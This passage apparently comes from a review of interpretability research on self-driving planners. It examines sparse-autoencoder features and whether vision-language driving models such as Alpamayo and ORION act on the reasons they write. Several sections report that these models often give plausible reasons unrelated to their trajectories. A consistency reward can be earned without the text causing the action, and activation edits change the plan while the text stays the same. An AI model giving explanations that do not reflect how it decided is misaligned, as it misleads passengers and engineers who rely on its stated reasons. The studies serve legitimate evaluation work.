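Gagvani and colleagues placed their autoencoder earlier in the planner, on a vector of 384 numbers that combines one front camera image, four seconds of the car's past motion and the route intent (straight, left or right). The planner generates 50 candidate trajectories from this vector and then scores them, so changing a feature can alter both the candidates and their scores. The autoencoder has 384 features, of which up to 24 are active at once.

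The team linked features that tended to be active in the same scenes, which produced four clusters containing 161 features in total. One was most active in slow driving straight ahead, one in fast driving straight ahead, one in left turns and one in right turns. Each scene's most active cluster matched the route intent 98.3 percent of the time. A different clustering method put 94.3 percent of the features in the same groups, so the clusters don't depend much on the method.

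But the planner receives the route intent as an input, and the past motion contains the speed. Recovering them shows that the autoencoder's features are orderly, but not that the planner has learned about the road. The match was 99.8 percent for straight driving, 92.9 percent for left turns and 86.4 percent for right turns. Together with the overall percentage, these figures imply that between 78 and 89 percent of the scenes had a straight route. The overall percentage is therefore less impressive than it looks, because a program that always predicted "straight" would be right in that share of scenes.

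The team then tested how much the features depend on the image. They combined each of 9,000 images with all three route intents and two past motions, one for a stopped car and one for a car moving steadily at about 6 meters per second. This gave 54,000 sets of feature values, whose variance they divided among the inputs:

| Source of variation | Share |
|---|---|
| Image alone | 14.3% |
| Route intent alone | 26.1% |
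| Past motion alone | 24.0% |
| Route intent combined with past motion | 16.9% |
| Image combined with one or both of the others | 18.5% |

The combined rows are interactions, in which the effect of one input depends on another. For example, a red light might change the features of a moving car but not those of a stopped one. The image is involved in 32.8 percent of the variation, so the features do more than copy the other inputs, but about two-thirds of the variation doesn't depend on the image. These shares depend on the test cases. If the moving car had been going faster, past motion might have had a larger share. The shares also measure how much the features vary, and a feature that varies little can still have a large effect on the plan.

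### Edited images and steered features

Gagvani and colleagues looked for features that respond to particular objects by editing the camera image while leaving the route intent and past motion unchanged. Their software proposed edits for 615 of 1,000 scenes, including 193 green lights turned red, 145 added pedestrians and 46 added stop signs. In one example, turning a light red strongly changed a few features and switched the plan from driving on to stopping.

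Some edits failed. In one scene, the image editor put a stop sign in an odd place and deleted parked cars. In another, adding a clearly visible stop sign barely shortened the planned path. The team cites such failures as its reason for focusing on edits that should make the car stop, where the link between image and plan was strongest. Their main results therefore probably overstate how well the features respond to visual changes in general.

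They also amplified single features in the 64 scenes where each was most active. Feature 137 had the clearest effect on braking. At the highest setting, it increased braking by 0.72 standard deviations, and the effect was in the same direction in all 64 scenes. Feature 326 moved the end of the path sideways in 95 percent of its scenes. These interventions show that single features can affect the plan consistently.

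What activates a feature does not reliably predict its effect. Feature 137 belongs to the cluster for fast driving straight ahead, yet amplifying it makes the car brake. For edits that should make the car stop, a feature's response to the edit had the same sign as the effect of amplifying it on braking in 61 percent of cases, compared with about 50 percent expected by chance. The correlation between the two was only 0.172. Across unedited scenes, whether a feature's activity rose or fell with braking correctly predicted the direction of its steering effect 57 percent of the time. For the curvature of the path, the figure was 40 percent. An engineer who names features by the scenes that activate them most will therefore often be wrong about what they do.

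### Better trajectory choices from an adapter

The features might also help improve a planner. Gagvani and colleagues trained an adapter, a small extra network that uses the features to predict the scorer's errors and correct the scores. The planner and its candidates stayed the same. The average displacement error of the chosen trajectories fell by 3.44 percent, which is about 5 centimeters for a planner with an average error of 1.40 meters.

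Most of this gain did not require a sparse autoencoder. An adapter that used the planner's original activity reduced the error by 2.74 percent, and one whose encoder started from random values and was trained directly on the task reduced it by 2.86 percent. The sparse features account for an additional 0.6 to 0.7 percentage points, or roughly 1 centimeter. The encoder computes these features from the original activity, so they can't add information, though they may make some of the existing information easier to use. The team doesn't report how much the results vary across repeated training runs, so it is unclear whether such a small difference is reproducible.

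This planner was tested only in open loop, and experiments on robots show why that matters. Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, inserted a sparse autoencoder into a robot-arm model after averaging activity across the steps of a planned movement. The reconstruction explained more than 95 percent of the variance, but the share of tasks the robot completed fell from 89.9 to 3.3 percent because the average no longer distinguished approaching an object from handling it. Grant and colleagues therefore accept a feature as part of the mechanism only if changing it has the expected effect while the robot is acting. For a planner, the equivalent test would be to amplify a braking feature in a closed-loop simulation and check whether the car stops before the crossing.

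## Driving models that give their reasons in words

Researchers have to name the features of a sparse autoencoder, and the names are often wrong. A driving model that outputs sentences learned its words from people, so a passenger can read its reasons without help. But those people were describing human drivers and did not know how the network decides.

### Learning to imitate onlookers

Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues (2018) presented BDD-X, one of the first large collections of driving explanations, in *Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles*. They showed dashcam videos of about 40 seconds to paid online workers who knew US driving rules, and asked them to imagine being a driving instructor. The workers marked when each action started and ended, then typed what the driver was doing and why in separate boxes. This produced over 26,000 annotated actions from 77 hours of driving.

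The workers were guessing at someone else's motives. Kim and colleagues acknowledge this and call the justifications post-hoc rationalizations. They add that nobody can currently write down a network's true reasons.

Their system had two parts. A controller computed attention weights over the image and predicted the car's acceleration and change of course. The team then froze the controller and trained a second network to write a sentence from the video and the controller's predictions. The sentence came after the decision, so it could not have caused it. It could still report the decision faithfully if both networks relied on the same evidence, so the team tried to align their attention. In one version, the text network received image features that the controller's attention had already weighted. In another, it had its own attention weights, and training added a penalty:

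penalty = λ × Σᵢ aᵢ log(aᵢ / bᵢ)

Here aᵢ is the controller's weight for image location i, bᵢ is the text network's weight, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the controller puts 0.8 of its attention on the car ahead and 0.2 elsewhere. The sum is zero if the text network does the same, about 0.19 if it divides its attention equally, and about 0.83 if it reverses the two weights.

In one scene where the controller attended to the car ahead, the aligned networks generated explanations that cited that car's slow speed, while an unaligned network generated the explanation that the car was turning right. However, the new system lacked the filter that Kim and Canny had used to remove attended regions with no effect.

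Human judges rated 66 percent of the explanations as correct with the penalty, 64 percent with no alignment and 62.4 percent with shared attention. The best and worst versions differ by only nine of the 250 clips. The judges assessed whether the explanation suited the video, which they could do without knowing anything about the controller.

### From answering questions to reasoning before acting

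By 2024, researchers were also training and testing models on questions about driving scenes. DriveLM connects questions about perception, prediction and planning, so that an answer about a pedestrian can lead to one about what the car should do. LingoQA, from Wayve, tests how well a model understands driving scenes. A correct answer about a pedestrian shows that the model can recognize her when asked, but the model may still plan a path without using that information.

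Other models write reasons as part of planning. Waymo's EMMA (2024) can write its reasoning and then its waypoints, all as ordinary text. AutoVLA (2025) outputs discrete action tokens, with or without reasoning first. In ORION (2025), a language model produces a single "planning token", a vector from which a separate planner generates the trajectory.

Two other designs divide the work of driving and explaining differently. In *Vision-Language Fusion for Real-Time Autonomous Driving*, Patapati, Srinivasan and Ambati (2025) describe XYZ-Drive, which computes steering and speed from an "act" token and starts its written reasons from a separate "reason" token. In *NaviDriveVLM*, Tao, Taghavi and colleagues (2026) use two models. The large one writes a scene description, a recommended action and a reason, and the small one reads this text along with the camera images and predicts the waypoints.

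### The Chain of Causation data

NVIDIA built *Alpamayo-R1*, published in November 2025, around a new dataset of written reasons. NVIDIA had found several faults in earlier datasets. Some explanations advised caution without naming an action. Some cited sunny weather or wide roads, which had no bearing on the decision. Others gave causes that appeared only after the driver had acted, because the annotators had watched the whole clip. NVIDIA calls this last fault causal confusion, although the term usually refers to a network that has learned the wrong cue.

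The new labels, called Chain of Causation, separate past from future. For a driver who brakes at a crossing, the key moment is half a second before the braking starts. An annotator first watches the two seconds before that moment and lists whatever might matter, such as the woman and the braking car. The annotator then watches the next six seconds and picks at most one decision about speed and one about steering from a fixed list. The written reason may cite only causes from the first step, plus the route or traffic rules where relevant. If several causes apply, the annotator should prefer the most immediate one. For a driver waiting behind a stopped car at a red light, the reason should therefore cite the car rather than the light.

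NVIDIA considers human-checked labels essential for about 10 percent of the data. For large-scale training, it had vision-language models such as GPT-5 write the labels, giving them the recorded trajectory and both past and future video. It then used GPT-5 to check labels through true-or-false questions, and these checks agreed with human checks 92 percent of the time. The structured labels scored 132.8 percent higher than free-form text on cause and effect.

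This fixes the faults NVIDIA identified, but the labels are still an onlooker's interpretation of why a human driver acted. A network trained on them can therefore learn to give the woman as its reason for braking, regardless of what made it brake.

### Training and the reward for agreement

NVIDIA started training from Cosmos-Reason, its vision-language model for physical tasks. In the first stage, the model learned to output a trajectory as 128 tokens, with an acceleration and a curvature for each of 64 waypoints. NVIDIA also trained a separate decoder, which produces the trajectory when the model drives. In the second stage, the model learned to imitate the Chain of Causation reasons and the recorded trajectories together. NVIDIA warns that after this stage a model may still cite causes that are not in the scene or write text that contradicts its trajectory.

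The third stage was reinforcement learning. The model generated several outputs for the same scene, and training made those that scored above the group's average more likely. One part of the score came from a large reasoning model, which graded from 0 to 5 how well the text matched the reference. Another part penalized collisions, jerky motion and distance from the recorded drive.

The consistency reward compares the text with the trajectory. Software converts the trajectory into simple actions such as "gentle decelerate" or "steer left", extracts the intended behavior from the text, and compares them using fixed rules. The reward is 1 if speed and steering both match, and 0 if either doesn't or the software can't identify a decision in the text. Here are four invented outputs for the pedestrian crossing:

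| Text | Trajectory | Consistency reward | Difference from average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop for the pedestrian | Stops | 1 | +0.25 |
| Stop for the parked van | Stops | 1 | +0.25 |
| Keep speed on a clear road | Drives on | 1 | +0.25 |
| Stop for the pedestrian | Drives on | 0 | −0.75 |

The rule checks the action in the text and ignores the cause, so it does not penalize the network for blaming the van. The text grade should penalize that answer, and the collision penalty should count against driving on. But if the network stops because of the brake lights and writes that it is stopping for the pedestrian, it gets full marks for both text and consistency.

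NVIDIA tested combinations of these rewards on a small version with 0.5 billion parameters:

| Rewards used | Text grade (0–5) | Consistency | ADE | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (supervised only) | 3.1 | 0.62 | 2.12 m | 6.9% |
| Text | 4.5 | 0.53 | 2.19 m | 5.8% |
| Text and consistency | 4.5 | 0.85 | 1.92 m | 6.2% |
| Text, consistency and safety | 4.4 | 0.83 | 1.94 m | 3.7% |

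Rewarding only the text raised the text's grade by almost half but made the trajectory match the text less often. Adding the consistency reward raised the match rate above its original level. However, the model could also earn this reward by getting better at predicting its own trajectory and writing text to match, so the improvement doesn't show that it learned to follow its text.

### Releases since Alpamayo-R1

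The version that developers can download has 10 billion parameters, and NVIDIA has renamed it Alpamayo 1. Later studies say its weights were trained only with supervised learning, so the gains from reinforcement learning in the table don't apply to it. NVIDIA (2026) used reinforcement learning for Alpamayo 1.5, released in March 2026. Results from one of these models may therefore not hold for the other.

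Alpamayo 2 Super followed in August with 34 billion parameters. According to NVIDIA's *LLM Info*, a reference page on the product family, all three models are meant to run in data centers and teach smaller models that run in cars. If a small model learns only to copy the large one's trajectories, the large model's reasons don't explain how the small one decides.

In November, NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026) introduced Alpamayo 2 Edge, a 2-billion-parameter model for use in cars that writes reasons only when needed. This saves time, since writing 40 tokens took 70 of the 99 milliseconds that *Alpamayo-R1* needed for each plan. But it leaves routine decisions without a stated reason.

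*Alpamayo-R1* has driven a test car in city traffic while giving its reasons in text. Little information is available about production cars. In August, NVIDIA expected the first production cars using small models trained with Alpamayo in late 2026 or early 2027. It lists spoken reasons for passengers as a possible use, but names no production car that offers them.

### Routes from the text to the trajectory

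Text can cause an action only if the part of the system that computes the trajectory receives the text or something computed from it.

| Route | Example | What computes the trajectory | Could the text cause the action? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waypoint or action tokens after the text | EMMA, AutoVLA | The language model, with its own text as input | Yes |
| Text passed to a second model | NaviDriveVLM | A small model that receives text and images | Yes |
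| Separate decoder | Alpamayo | A decoder that reads the language model's internal state | Yes |
| Planning token | ORION | A planner that receives one compressed vector | Only if the model computes the token after the text |
| Separate planning head | XYZ-Drive | A small network that reads the "act" token | No |

A "yes" means only that an effect is possible. A model that writes the text first computes

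P(text, trajectory | scene) = P(text | scene) × P(trajectory | scene, text)

The last term may hardly depend on the text. If the images already show the woman, a sentence about her does little to help predict the recorded trajectory, so a model can ignore the sentence and still do well in training.

In Alpamayo, the language model stores vectors called keys and values for every token it processes. Kim, Son and colleagues (2026) explain in *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* that each layer of the trajectory decoder can read the stored vectors from the matching layer of the language model. These include the vectors for the images, the car's past motion and the written reason, so the decoder can use the reason but doesn't have to. The decoder starts from random noise and refines it over several steps into accelerations and curvatures.

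They also found that writing the text and planning the trajectory depend on partly different units of the language model, especially in its later layers. Removing units that mattered little for the text left the reasons intact but made the trajectory worse, so a fluent reason does not guarantee that the planning still works.

On difficult recorded scenes, *Alpamayo-R1* had an error of 0.868 meters, compared with 0.994 for a version trained to output only trajectories. The written sentence may have helped, but learning to write reasons may also have improved the internal vectors that the decoder uses. If that explains the gain, the car could plan just as well without writing anything.

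In NaviDriveVLM, the small model receives the actual words, so an engineer can read exactly the text it was given, but it also receives the images. The large model also receives a driving command, which Tao and colleagues derived from the recorded future path. One of the six possible commands is to decelerate and stop. When the large model recommends stopping, it may have copied that from the command and then generated a reason from the images.

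A planning token is harder to inspect because it is a list of numbers. Even if ORION's token comes after the text, an engineer can't tell by reading it whether the compression preserved the reason for stopping.

### How researchers score the text

The older scores count words or phrases that the generated text shares with a human reference. BLEU counts matching sequences of words, METEOR also accepts related word forms and synonyms, and CIDEr gives more weight to phrases that are rare in the dataset. If the reference is "because the light is red", the wrong explanation "because the light is green" shares four of its five words, while "since it must wait at the signal", which could be right, shares only "the".

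Kim and colleagues took clips from the BDD-X data for which two workers had described the action in identical words, and compared the workers' justifications. The average CIDEr score was 200.72. When the justifications came from different videos with the same action, the score was still 136.72, more than two-thirds as high. A network that learns which reason usually goes with stopping can therefore score well without finding the cause of a particular stop.

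Judge models are better at recognizing paraphrases. The grader in *Alpamayo-R1* compares the text with a reference reason and one camera frame. LingoQA has its own judge model, on which Alpamayo 2 Super scored 79.2 and Alpamayo 1.5 scored 74.2. NVIDIA has since released AlpaJudge, which comes in versions with and without a reference text. NVIDIA calibrated it to human ratings, which makes it a better measure of plausibility.

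None of these scores depends on how the network decided, so the same sentence gets the same score whether the network stopped for the woman or for the brake lights. A model that isn't driving can score higher than one that is. On NVIDIA's reasoning benchmark, the general-purpose model GPT-5.5 scored 0.502 and the driving model Alpamayo 2 Super scored 0.433.

Alpamayo 2 Super can also write reasons for a trajectory that already exists. When it labels recordings, it normally receives the path the car then drove. If that path isn't available, NVIDIA shows developers how to have the model plan a trajectory first and then write a reason for it. The reason can't have caused that trajectory, but it could still match an expert's annotation and get a high score.

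### Whether producing both together removes mismatches

Patapati and colleagues argue that explanations computed after a decision can mislead people, partly because they may lag behind updates to the driving model. They favor models that produce the action and the reason in the same pass, and write that this "eliminates potential mismatches". It does solve the problem of updates, because the action and the reason always come from the same version of the model.

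The rest of the claim is much harder to defend. XYZ-Drive's "act" and "reason" tokens lead to separate outputs, and the training objective contains terms for steering, speed, smoothness and collisions but none for the text. The experiments measure how well the car drives but don't compare its reasons with its actions. NVIDIA's results also count against the claim, because its small supervised model learned reasons and trajectories as one sequence, yet the two agreed only 62 percent of the time.

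Reinforcement learning raised that figure to 85 percent. But even full agreement would not show whether the text had any effect, because the images could lead the model to stop and, separately, to write the sentence.

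## Tests of whether the stated reasons cause the maneuver

If writing a reason helps a model plan, a model trained without reasons should drive worse. Song, Huai and colleagues (2025) tested this in *More Than Meets the Eye?* with about 50,000 training examples built from nuPlan recordings. Each example contains camera images, a text description of the car's speed, past motion and route, a written analysis that ends in a driving decision, and the path the human driver took. GPT-4.1 wrote most of the analysis and received the driver's future path when it wrote the decision. The team then trained versions of one 7-billion-parameter vision-language model, leaving out something different each time. The table gives their scores out of 100 for three-second plans.

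| What the model had | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score | ADE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything, with reasons | 92.56 | 92.38 | 0.33 m |
| Everything, without reasons | 92.58 | 92.60 | 0.33 m |
| No images and no reasons | 92.92 | 92.54 | 0.32 m |
| Reasons, but no past motion | 82.82 | 87.93 | 0.78 m |
| Reasons, but no speed, past motion or route | 54.56 | 79.19 | 2.26 m |

Leaving out the reasons had almost no effect, even when the images were left out too. Leaving out the text about the car's own state lowered the score by 38 points in open-loop testing. Song and colleagues conclude that the models plan mainly from that text and that their reasoning is a byproduct of training.

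The bottom row is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because the images all come from a single moment and don't show how fast the car is moving. Even a model that reasoned perfectly about the street would plan badly if its input didn't show whether the car was doing 2 or 12 meters per second. The blind model's score also counts against the benchmark, because a score of 92.92 without any view of the road leaves little room for reasoning about the road to improve it.

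The team also edited the reasons of a trained model. They replaced its driving decision with an incompatible one from another scene, then let it generate the trajectory. Manalu and colleagues write that the study made no such edit, but the study's current version includes one. The open-loop score was 92.39, almost the same as before. However, this score counts a three-second plan as a miss only if some waypoint is more than 6 meters from the recorded position, so the new decision could have moved the plan by several meters without lowering the score. The closed-loop score of 92.17 is stronger evidence that the decision has little effect on the plan, but it doesn't measure how far the plan moved either.

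Their clearest evidence comes from giving the model false information about its own motion. In every output they inspected after mirroring the car's past path from left to right, the planned maneuver changed direction but the text still described the correct one. In another test, they added a false sideways velocity equal to a tenth of the car's speed. This moved the end of the planned path by an average of 5.89 meters, about twice as far as the false velocity alone would have carried the car. In both tests, the model could give a sound reason while planning a path unrelated to it.

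### Comparing the text with the scene and the plan

Song and colleagues trained their models for the experiment. Mayumu, Deng and Mukala (2026), in *Is VLA Reasoning Faithful?*, examined the released version of Alpamayo-R1 instead. They ran it three times on each of 100 recorded scenes, changing only the random seed. Software then searched the 300 texts for keywords covering ten kinds of object and ten kinds of action. It compared the objects with automatic labels of what was near the car, using

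entity fidelity = (objects both named and present) / (objects named or relevant)

The average was 35.3 percent. The stated action matched the trajectory 49.6 percent of the time. The mean of these two figures is the main result, 42.5 percent fidelity.

The formula penalizes short reasons. If the model writes that it is stopping for the pedestrian, and the scene also contains a car ahead and a car in the next lane, the sentence names one of three relevant objects and scores 33 percent, even if the pedestrian is the only reason for stopping. NVIDIA trained Alpamayo to give the most immediate cause, so a low score partly reflects that training.

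The count of 94 "missed pedestrians" has a similar problem. A person counted as relevant up to 30 meters ahead of or behind the car and up to 15 meters to either side, a range that includes people on the sidewalk whom the car has already passed. "Missed" means that the text contained no matching keyword, so the planner may still have reacted to the person. The 94 cases are from 282 outputs, three per scene, so they could come from as few as 32 scenes.

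Mayumu and colleagues separately report 48.3 percent consistency between the text and the trajectory. Texts about keeping the lane or nudging sideways always matched the trajectory, compared with 62.1 percent of texts about stopping and 69 percent of those about slowing. A text about stopping counted as a match only if the planned speed fell below 0.5 meters per second by the end of the plan. A car that brakes evenly from 14 meters per second for a light 80 meters away needs more than 11 seconds to stop, so a sensible 6.4-second plan would end before the car stopped and would count as a mismatch.

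All four of these percentages are higher than the average of 48.3. The team also lists only 78 mismatches, although it rates 53.3 percent of the outputs, or about 160, as having low consistency, and it doesn't explain the gap. Perhaps the keyword search found no action to check in many of the texts. Either way, the 48.3 percent isn't a reliable measure of how often the car did what the text stated.

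Their formal definition of faithfulness also points the wrong way. With R for the text, T for the trajectory and X for the scene, they require

I(R; T | X) ≈ 0

The left side measures how much someone who already knows the scene can learn about the trajectory from the text. It is zero for a model whose text has no effect on its driving. A model that sometimes picks one reason and sometimes another, and drives accordingly, would fail the test.

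### Degrading the camera images

Mayumu and colleagues also blurred the front camera image and covered a tenth of it. The text and the trajectory both changed in 83.4 percent of cases, which they classify as faithful. Only the trajectory changed in 14.3 percent, which they call silent failures. But blur can change both the text and the trajectory without one depending on the other. Some of the changes may also have been random, because the text differed between runs on the same unaltered images in 88 of the 100 scenes.

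In *Lost in Fog*, Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026), both at NVIDIA, controlled for the randomness by resetting the seed before each run. They ran Alpamayo-R1 on 1,996 recorded scenes and then repeated each one under eight conditions: four levels of noise, darkness, glare, light fog and heavy fog. The text stayed exactly the same in 10,525 of the 15,968 comparisons, and in these the trajectory moved by 4.1 meters on average. When at least one word changed, the trajectory moved by 21.8 meters on average.

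These distances are much larger than average displacement errors would be, because the formula adds up the squared distances at all 64 waypoints before taking the square root. Dividing by √64, or 8, gives a typical distance per waypoint of about 0.5 meters when the text stayed the same and 2.7 meters when it changed. This fits the other results, since the heaviest noise raised the average error against the recorded drive only from 2.00 to 2.30 meters.

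A change in the text could still serve as a warning. Under mild noise, the text changed in 79 percent of the cases with large deviations and gave a false alarm in 4 percent of the other cases. Under the heaviest noise, the figures were 63 and 27 percent. But to use this on the road, the car would need a clean image for comparison, which it doesn't have in fog.

Priyadershi and Frtunikj call the link between the text and the trajectory correlational. In one of their examples, the text changed under severe noise from following the car ahead at a distance to keeping the lane because nothing needed attention. The model had apparently lost track of the car, which could have changed the text and the trajectory separately.

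Priyadershi and Frtunikj also ran Alpamayo-R1 without its reasons, by allowing it to write only a single token. Averaged over the clean images and the eight conditions, the error was 2.33 meters without reasons and 2.06 meters with them, an improvement of 11.8 percent. Song and colleagues' models planned equally well without reasons, but they had trained a separate model to plan without text. Alpamayo-R1 learned to plan with a sentence in place, so removing the sentence may hurt planning because the input is unfamiliar, whatever the sentence contained. Priyadershi and Frtunikj acknowledge that they changed the number of tokens as well as the reasoning, and suggest dummy text of the same length as a better control.

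### Replacing the text in a simulator

In *VLADriveBench*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues at Uber AV Labs (2026) replaced only the text of ORION, Alpamayo-R1 and Alpamayo 1.5 in the CARLA simulator. They first measured how often the text and the driving agreed about speed, converting each into a set of plausible actions (accelerate, maintain or decelerate) and counting an agreement if the sets overlapped.

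ORION did best on this measure, with agreement of at least 74 percent in every type of scene and at every distance. Agreement for Alpamayo 1.5 fell as low as 13 percent when it was 10 to 20 meters from a stopped car blocking its lane. The team found that the Alpamayo models tended to slow down early and then crawl, while still outputting instructions to slow down.

Then they replaced the text. To check the procedure, they first took out each model's own text and put it back. This left Alpamayo's trajectories unchanged and moved ORION's by less than 2 millimeters. The table shows how other texts changed the distance ORION planned to cover in three seconds on an empty city street.

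| Text given to ORION | Average change |
|---|---|
| One of its own texts that had led to braking | −0.43 m |
| The same words in random order | −0.42 m |
| The word "depicts" repeated to the same length | −0.82 m |
| Slow down and stop for a pedestrian | +0.19 m |
| Slow down and stop for a red light | +0.22 m |

The shuffled words worked as well as the original sentences, and one meaningless word worked better. The text that led to braking recommended keeping speed, while instructions to stop made the planned path longer. When these plans drove the car in the simulator, it averaged about 8.2 meters per second with the pedestrian text, compared with 6.5 with ORION's own text. The text affects ORION's plan, but its meaning doesn't explain the effect. ORION's high agreement score must come mostly from the images, which influence the text and the plan separately.

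The two Alpamayo models responded in the direction the text called for. These are the changes in the distance they planned to cover in two seconds, again on the empty street:

| Inserted text | Alpamayo 1.5 | Alpamayo-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Stop for a pedestrian blocking the lane | −0.346 m | −0.043 m |
| Stop for a stationary car blocking the lane | −0.391 m | −0.066 m |
| Accelerate because the road is clear | +0.083 m | +0.051 m |

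The effects build up when the model drives. After 5.9 seconds, Alpamayo 1.5 had covered 20.1 meters less with the text about the stationary car inserted at every step than with its own text, and 14.9 meters less with the pedestrian text.

The opposite effects of "stop" and "accelerate" are good evidence that the sentence's content affects Alpamayo 1.5's plan, but they don't show how much of the sentence matters. Nguyen and colleagues report no shuffled version for Alpamayo, so the word "stop" alone might have the same effect. In that case the plan would depend on the stated action but not on the stated reason.

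Nguyen and colleagues attribute the stronger response of Alpamayo 1.5 to reinforcement learning, which NVIDIA used partly to make the text and the trajectory agree. That is plausible, but they also report that this model has a stronger language backbone and more training data than Alpamayo-R1. Manalu and colleagues, however, describe the two models as differing only in their final training. If the backbone and training data also differ, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

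### Editing the text on recorded drives

Manalu and colleagues, at the Korean institute KAIST, used real footage and four models: AutoVLA, ORION, Alpamayo-R1 and Alpamayo 1.5. They let each model write its reasoning, edited it, and had the model plan again from the edited text with the same images and the same random seed. They compared each edited version with a paraphrase:

effect of edit = ADE(edited plan, original plan) − ADE(paraphrase plan, original plan)

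Suppose changing "stop for the pedestrian" to "keep speed" moves the plan by 0.9 meters, while rewording it as "halt for the person crossing" moves the plan by 0.3 meters. The effect of the changed meaning is then the difference, 0.6 meters.

Two of the edits removed the content, one by deleting the text and the other by replacing it with dots of the same length. The other three changed the decision. In one, a language model rewrote it, for instance from nudging left to nudging right. In another, a fixed template negated it, and in the third, the team inserted a decision from a different scene. For comparison, they also blanked the cameras. The table gives the effects in meters. ORION's scenes come from DriveLM, and the others from NVIDIA's driving recordings.

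| Model | Deleted | Dots | Other scene's decision | Rewritten decision | Negated decision | Blank cameras |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 0.667 | 0.440 | 0.112 | 0.261 | 0.037 | 2.58 |
| ORION | 0.178 | 0.194 | 0.022 | −0.018 | 0.107 | 2.41 |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 0.219 | 0.027 | 0.070 | 0.483 | 0.101 | 3.24 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 0.005 | 0.098 | 0.475 | 0.639 | 0.600 | 3.28 |

Removing the text affected AutoVLA and ORION most, and changing the decision stated in it affected them less. For ORION, rewriting the decision had no more effect than a paraphrase. This matches the shuffled-word result, although Manalu's team used recorded drives and a different kind of edit. AutoVLA showed the same pattern on a second dataset.

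The results for Alpamayo-R1 are harder to interpret. Rewriting the stated decision moved the model's plan by almost half a meter, but negating it moved the plan by only a tenth of a meter. If the plan followed the stated decision, both changes should have had a clear effect. Replacing the text with dots had almost no effect, while deleting it had a moderate one. This difference supports the suspicion that the gain from reasoning in *Lost in Fog* came at least partly from having some text in place, whatever it contained.

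Alpamayo 1.5 responded to all three changes of decision. The largest effect was 0.639 meters, and blanking the cameras moved the plan by 3.28 meters:

0.639 / 3.28 = 0.195

The rewritten decision therefore had 19.5 percent of the effect of blanking the cameras, which Manalu and colleagues describe as weak coupling. But this doesn't mean that the text accounts for 19.5 percent of the decision, because the two effects aren't shares of a common total. Blanking the cameras removes the whole street, including the lane and all other road users, while the edit changes one sentence that the images may contradict. A good planner should give such a sentence limited weight. The rewritten decision also moved the end of the plan by 2.09 meters more than the paraphrase did, which could put the bumper a meter onto the pedestrian crossing instead of a meter short of it.

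Deleting the text affected Alpamayo 1.5 hardly more than paraphrasing it did. On average, the model's own sentence seems to add little to what the images already provide, although a false sentence can change the plan.

Even in a model that responds to its text, the plan can also change while the text stays almost the same. *Say the Same, Act Differently* (2026) reports experiments that changed the planned action by altering the internal activity of Alpamayo's later layers, under a limit that kept the text almost unchanged.

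### Removing the objects a reason cites

In a second experiment, Manalu and colleagues erased the object named in the text as the reason for the maneuver, without changing the text itself. They erased 157 objects cited by Alpamayo 1.5, 164 cited by Alpamayo-R1 and 104 cited by AutoVLA, in every camera view and frame where the object was visible. Each model then generated a new reason and a new trajectory.

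The new reasons never cited the erased object as still there, which is encouraging because it means the models weren't just repeating stock explanations. But the trajectory didn't always follow the new reason. In one scene, Alpamayo 1.5 first wrote that it would nudge right because of a stopped truck on the left. After the edit, it wrote that it would nudge left because of a vehicle entering from the right, but its trajectory hardly changed.

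The team found such cases by inspecting the outputs and doesn't report how common they were. The experiment therefore shows that the text depends on the objects it names, but not how often the plan also depends on them.

### Whether the car goes the way the text states

Manalu and colleagues also checked the models' unedited outputs. They selected scenes in which the text specified a move to the left or right and recorded which side the trajectory ended on.

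| Model | Matches | Rate | Median distance between "left" and "right" endpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA (DriveLM) | 187 of 202 | 92.6% | 7.06 m |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 59 of 121 | 48.8% | 0.27 m |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 71 of 155 | 45.8% | 0.01 m |

The models that did worst here responded most when their stated decision was rewritten. AutoVLA usually drives the way its text states, but changing the stated decision moves its plan relatively little. It also receives a driving instruction, which could cause both the text and the turn. Agreement between them would then be high even if the text had no effect, as with ORION in the simulator.

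The two Alpamayo results are about what one would get by tossing a coin, but the endpoint is a poor test of small sideways movements. Alpamayo's reasons often describe a nudge within the lane, and its plans cover 6.4 seconds. At 10 meters per second the car travels 64 meters in that time. If the road bends gently to the right with a radius of 500 meters, the lane itself moves sideways by about

64² / (2 × 500) = 4.1 m

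A car that nudges half a meter to the left of its lane would end 3.6 meters to the right of the line it was heading along at the start. The test would count this as a contradiction, although the car did what the text described. A car that moves left around a parked van and then returns to the center of its lane could also end on either side of that line.

AutoVLA's endpoints were 7 meters apart, which suggests that many of its cases were real turns, for which the endpoint is a good measure. Bends in the road can't fully explain the Alpamayo models' results, because nudges on straight roads should have pushed the match rate above half. But if most of the roads curved, or most of the cars returned to the middle of the lane, 155 scenes may be too few to show this increase.

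Mayumu and colleagues found the opposite for Alpamayo-R1, where every nudge matched its text. They give explicit rules for stopping, slowing and turning but none for nudging, so their check of nudges may have been too lenient. Measuring the car's position relative to its lane, as the checks in the next section do, would be fairer than either method.

### Two verdicts on Alpamayo 1.5

Nguyen and colleagues call the text of Alpamayo 1.5 "strongly causal", while Manalu and colleagues conclude that reasoning and behavior are weakly coupled in the models they tested. Much of the disagreement comes from their different baselines. Nguyen's team compared the change in the plan with the plan's ordinary variation between runs, so a consistent change of 0.39 meters stands out. Manalu's team divided a change of 0.64 meters by the effect of blanking the cameras, which makes the change look small.

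The effects themselves are closer than the verdicts. If the 0.391 meters lost after two seconds came from steady extra braking, the loss would grow with the square of the time:

0.391 × (6.4 / 2)² = 4.0 m

That is the loss at the end of a 6.4-second plan. The average over the whole plan would be a third of it, or 1.3 meters. Manalu's team measured 2.09 meters at the end and 0.64 meters on average, so the effect in the simulator was about twice as large by this rough estimate. Part of the difference is because only Manalu's team subtracted the effect of a paraphrase.

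The simulator probably accounts for some of the rest. NVIDIA trained Alpamayo on real recordings, which look different from CARLA's computer-drawn streets. Nguyen and colleagues expect that this difference weakened the influence of the images and strengthened that of the text, and they treat the size of their effects as an upper limit. This caution doesn't apply to ORION, which was trained in CARLA.

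The studies also tested different maneuvers. Nguyen's team inserted commands to stop or speed up, while the chance-level result from KAIST concerns left and right. A model could follow its text about speed but not about direction. Manalu's edits changed speed, direction or both, but the published averages don't separate these cases.

### When the text is wrong

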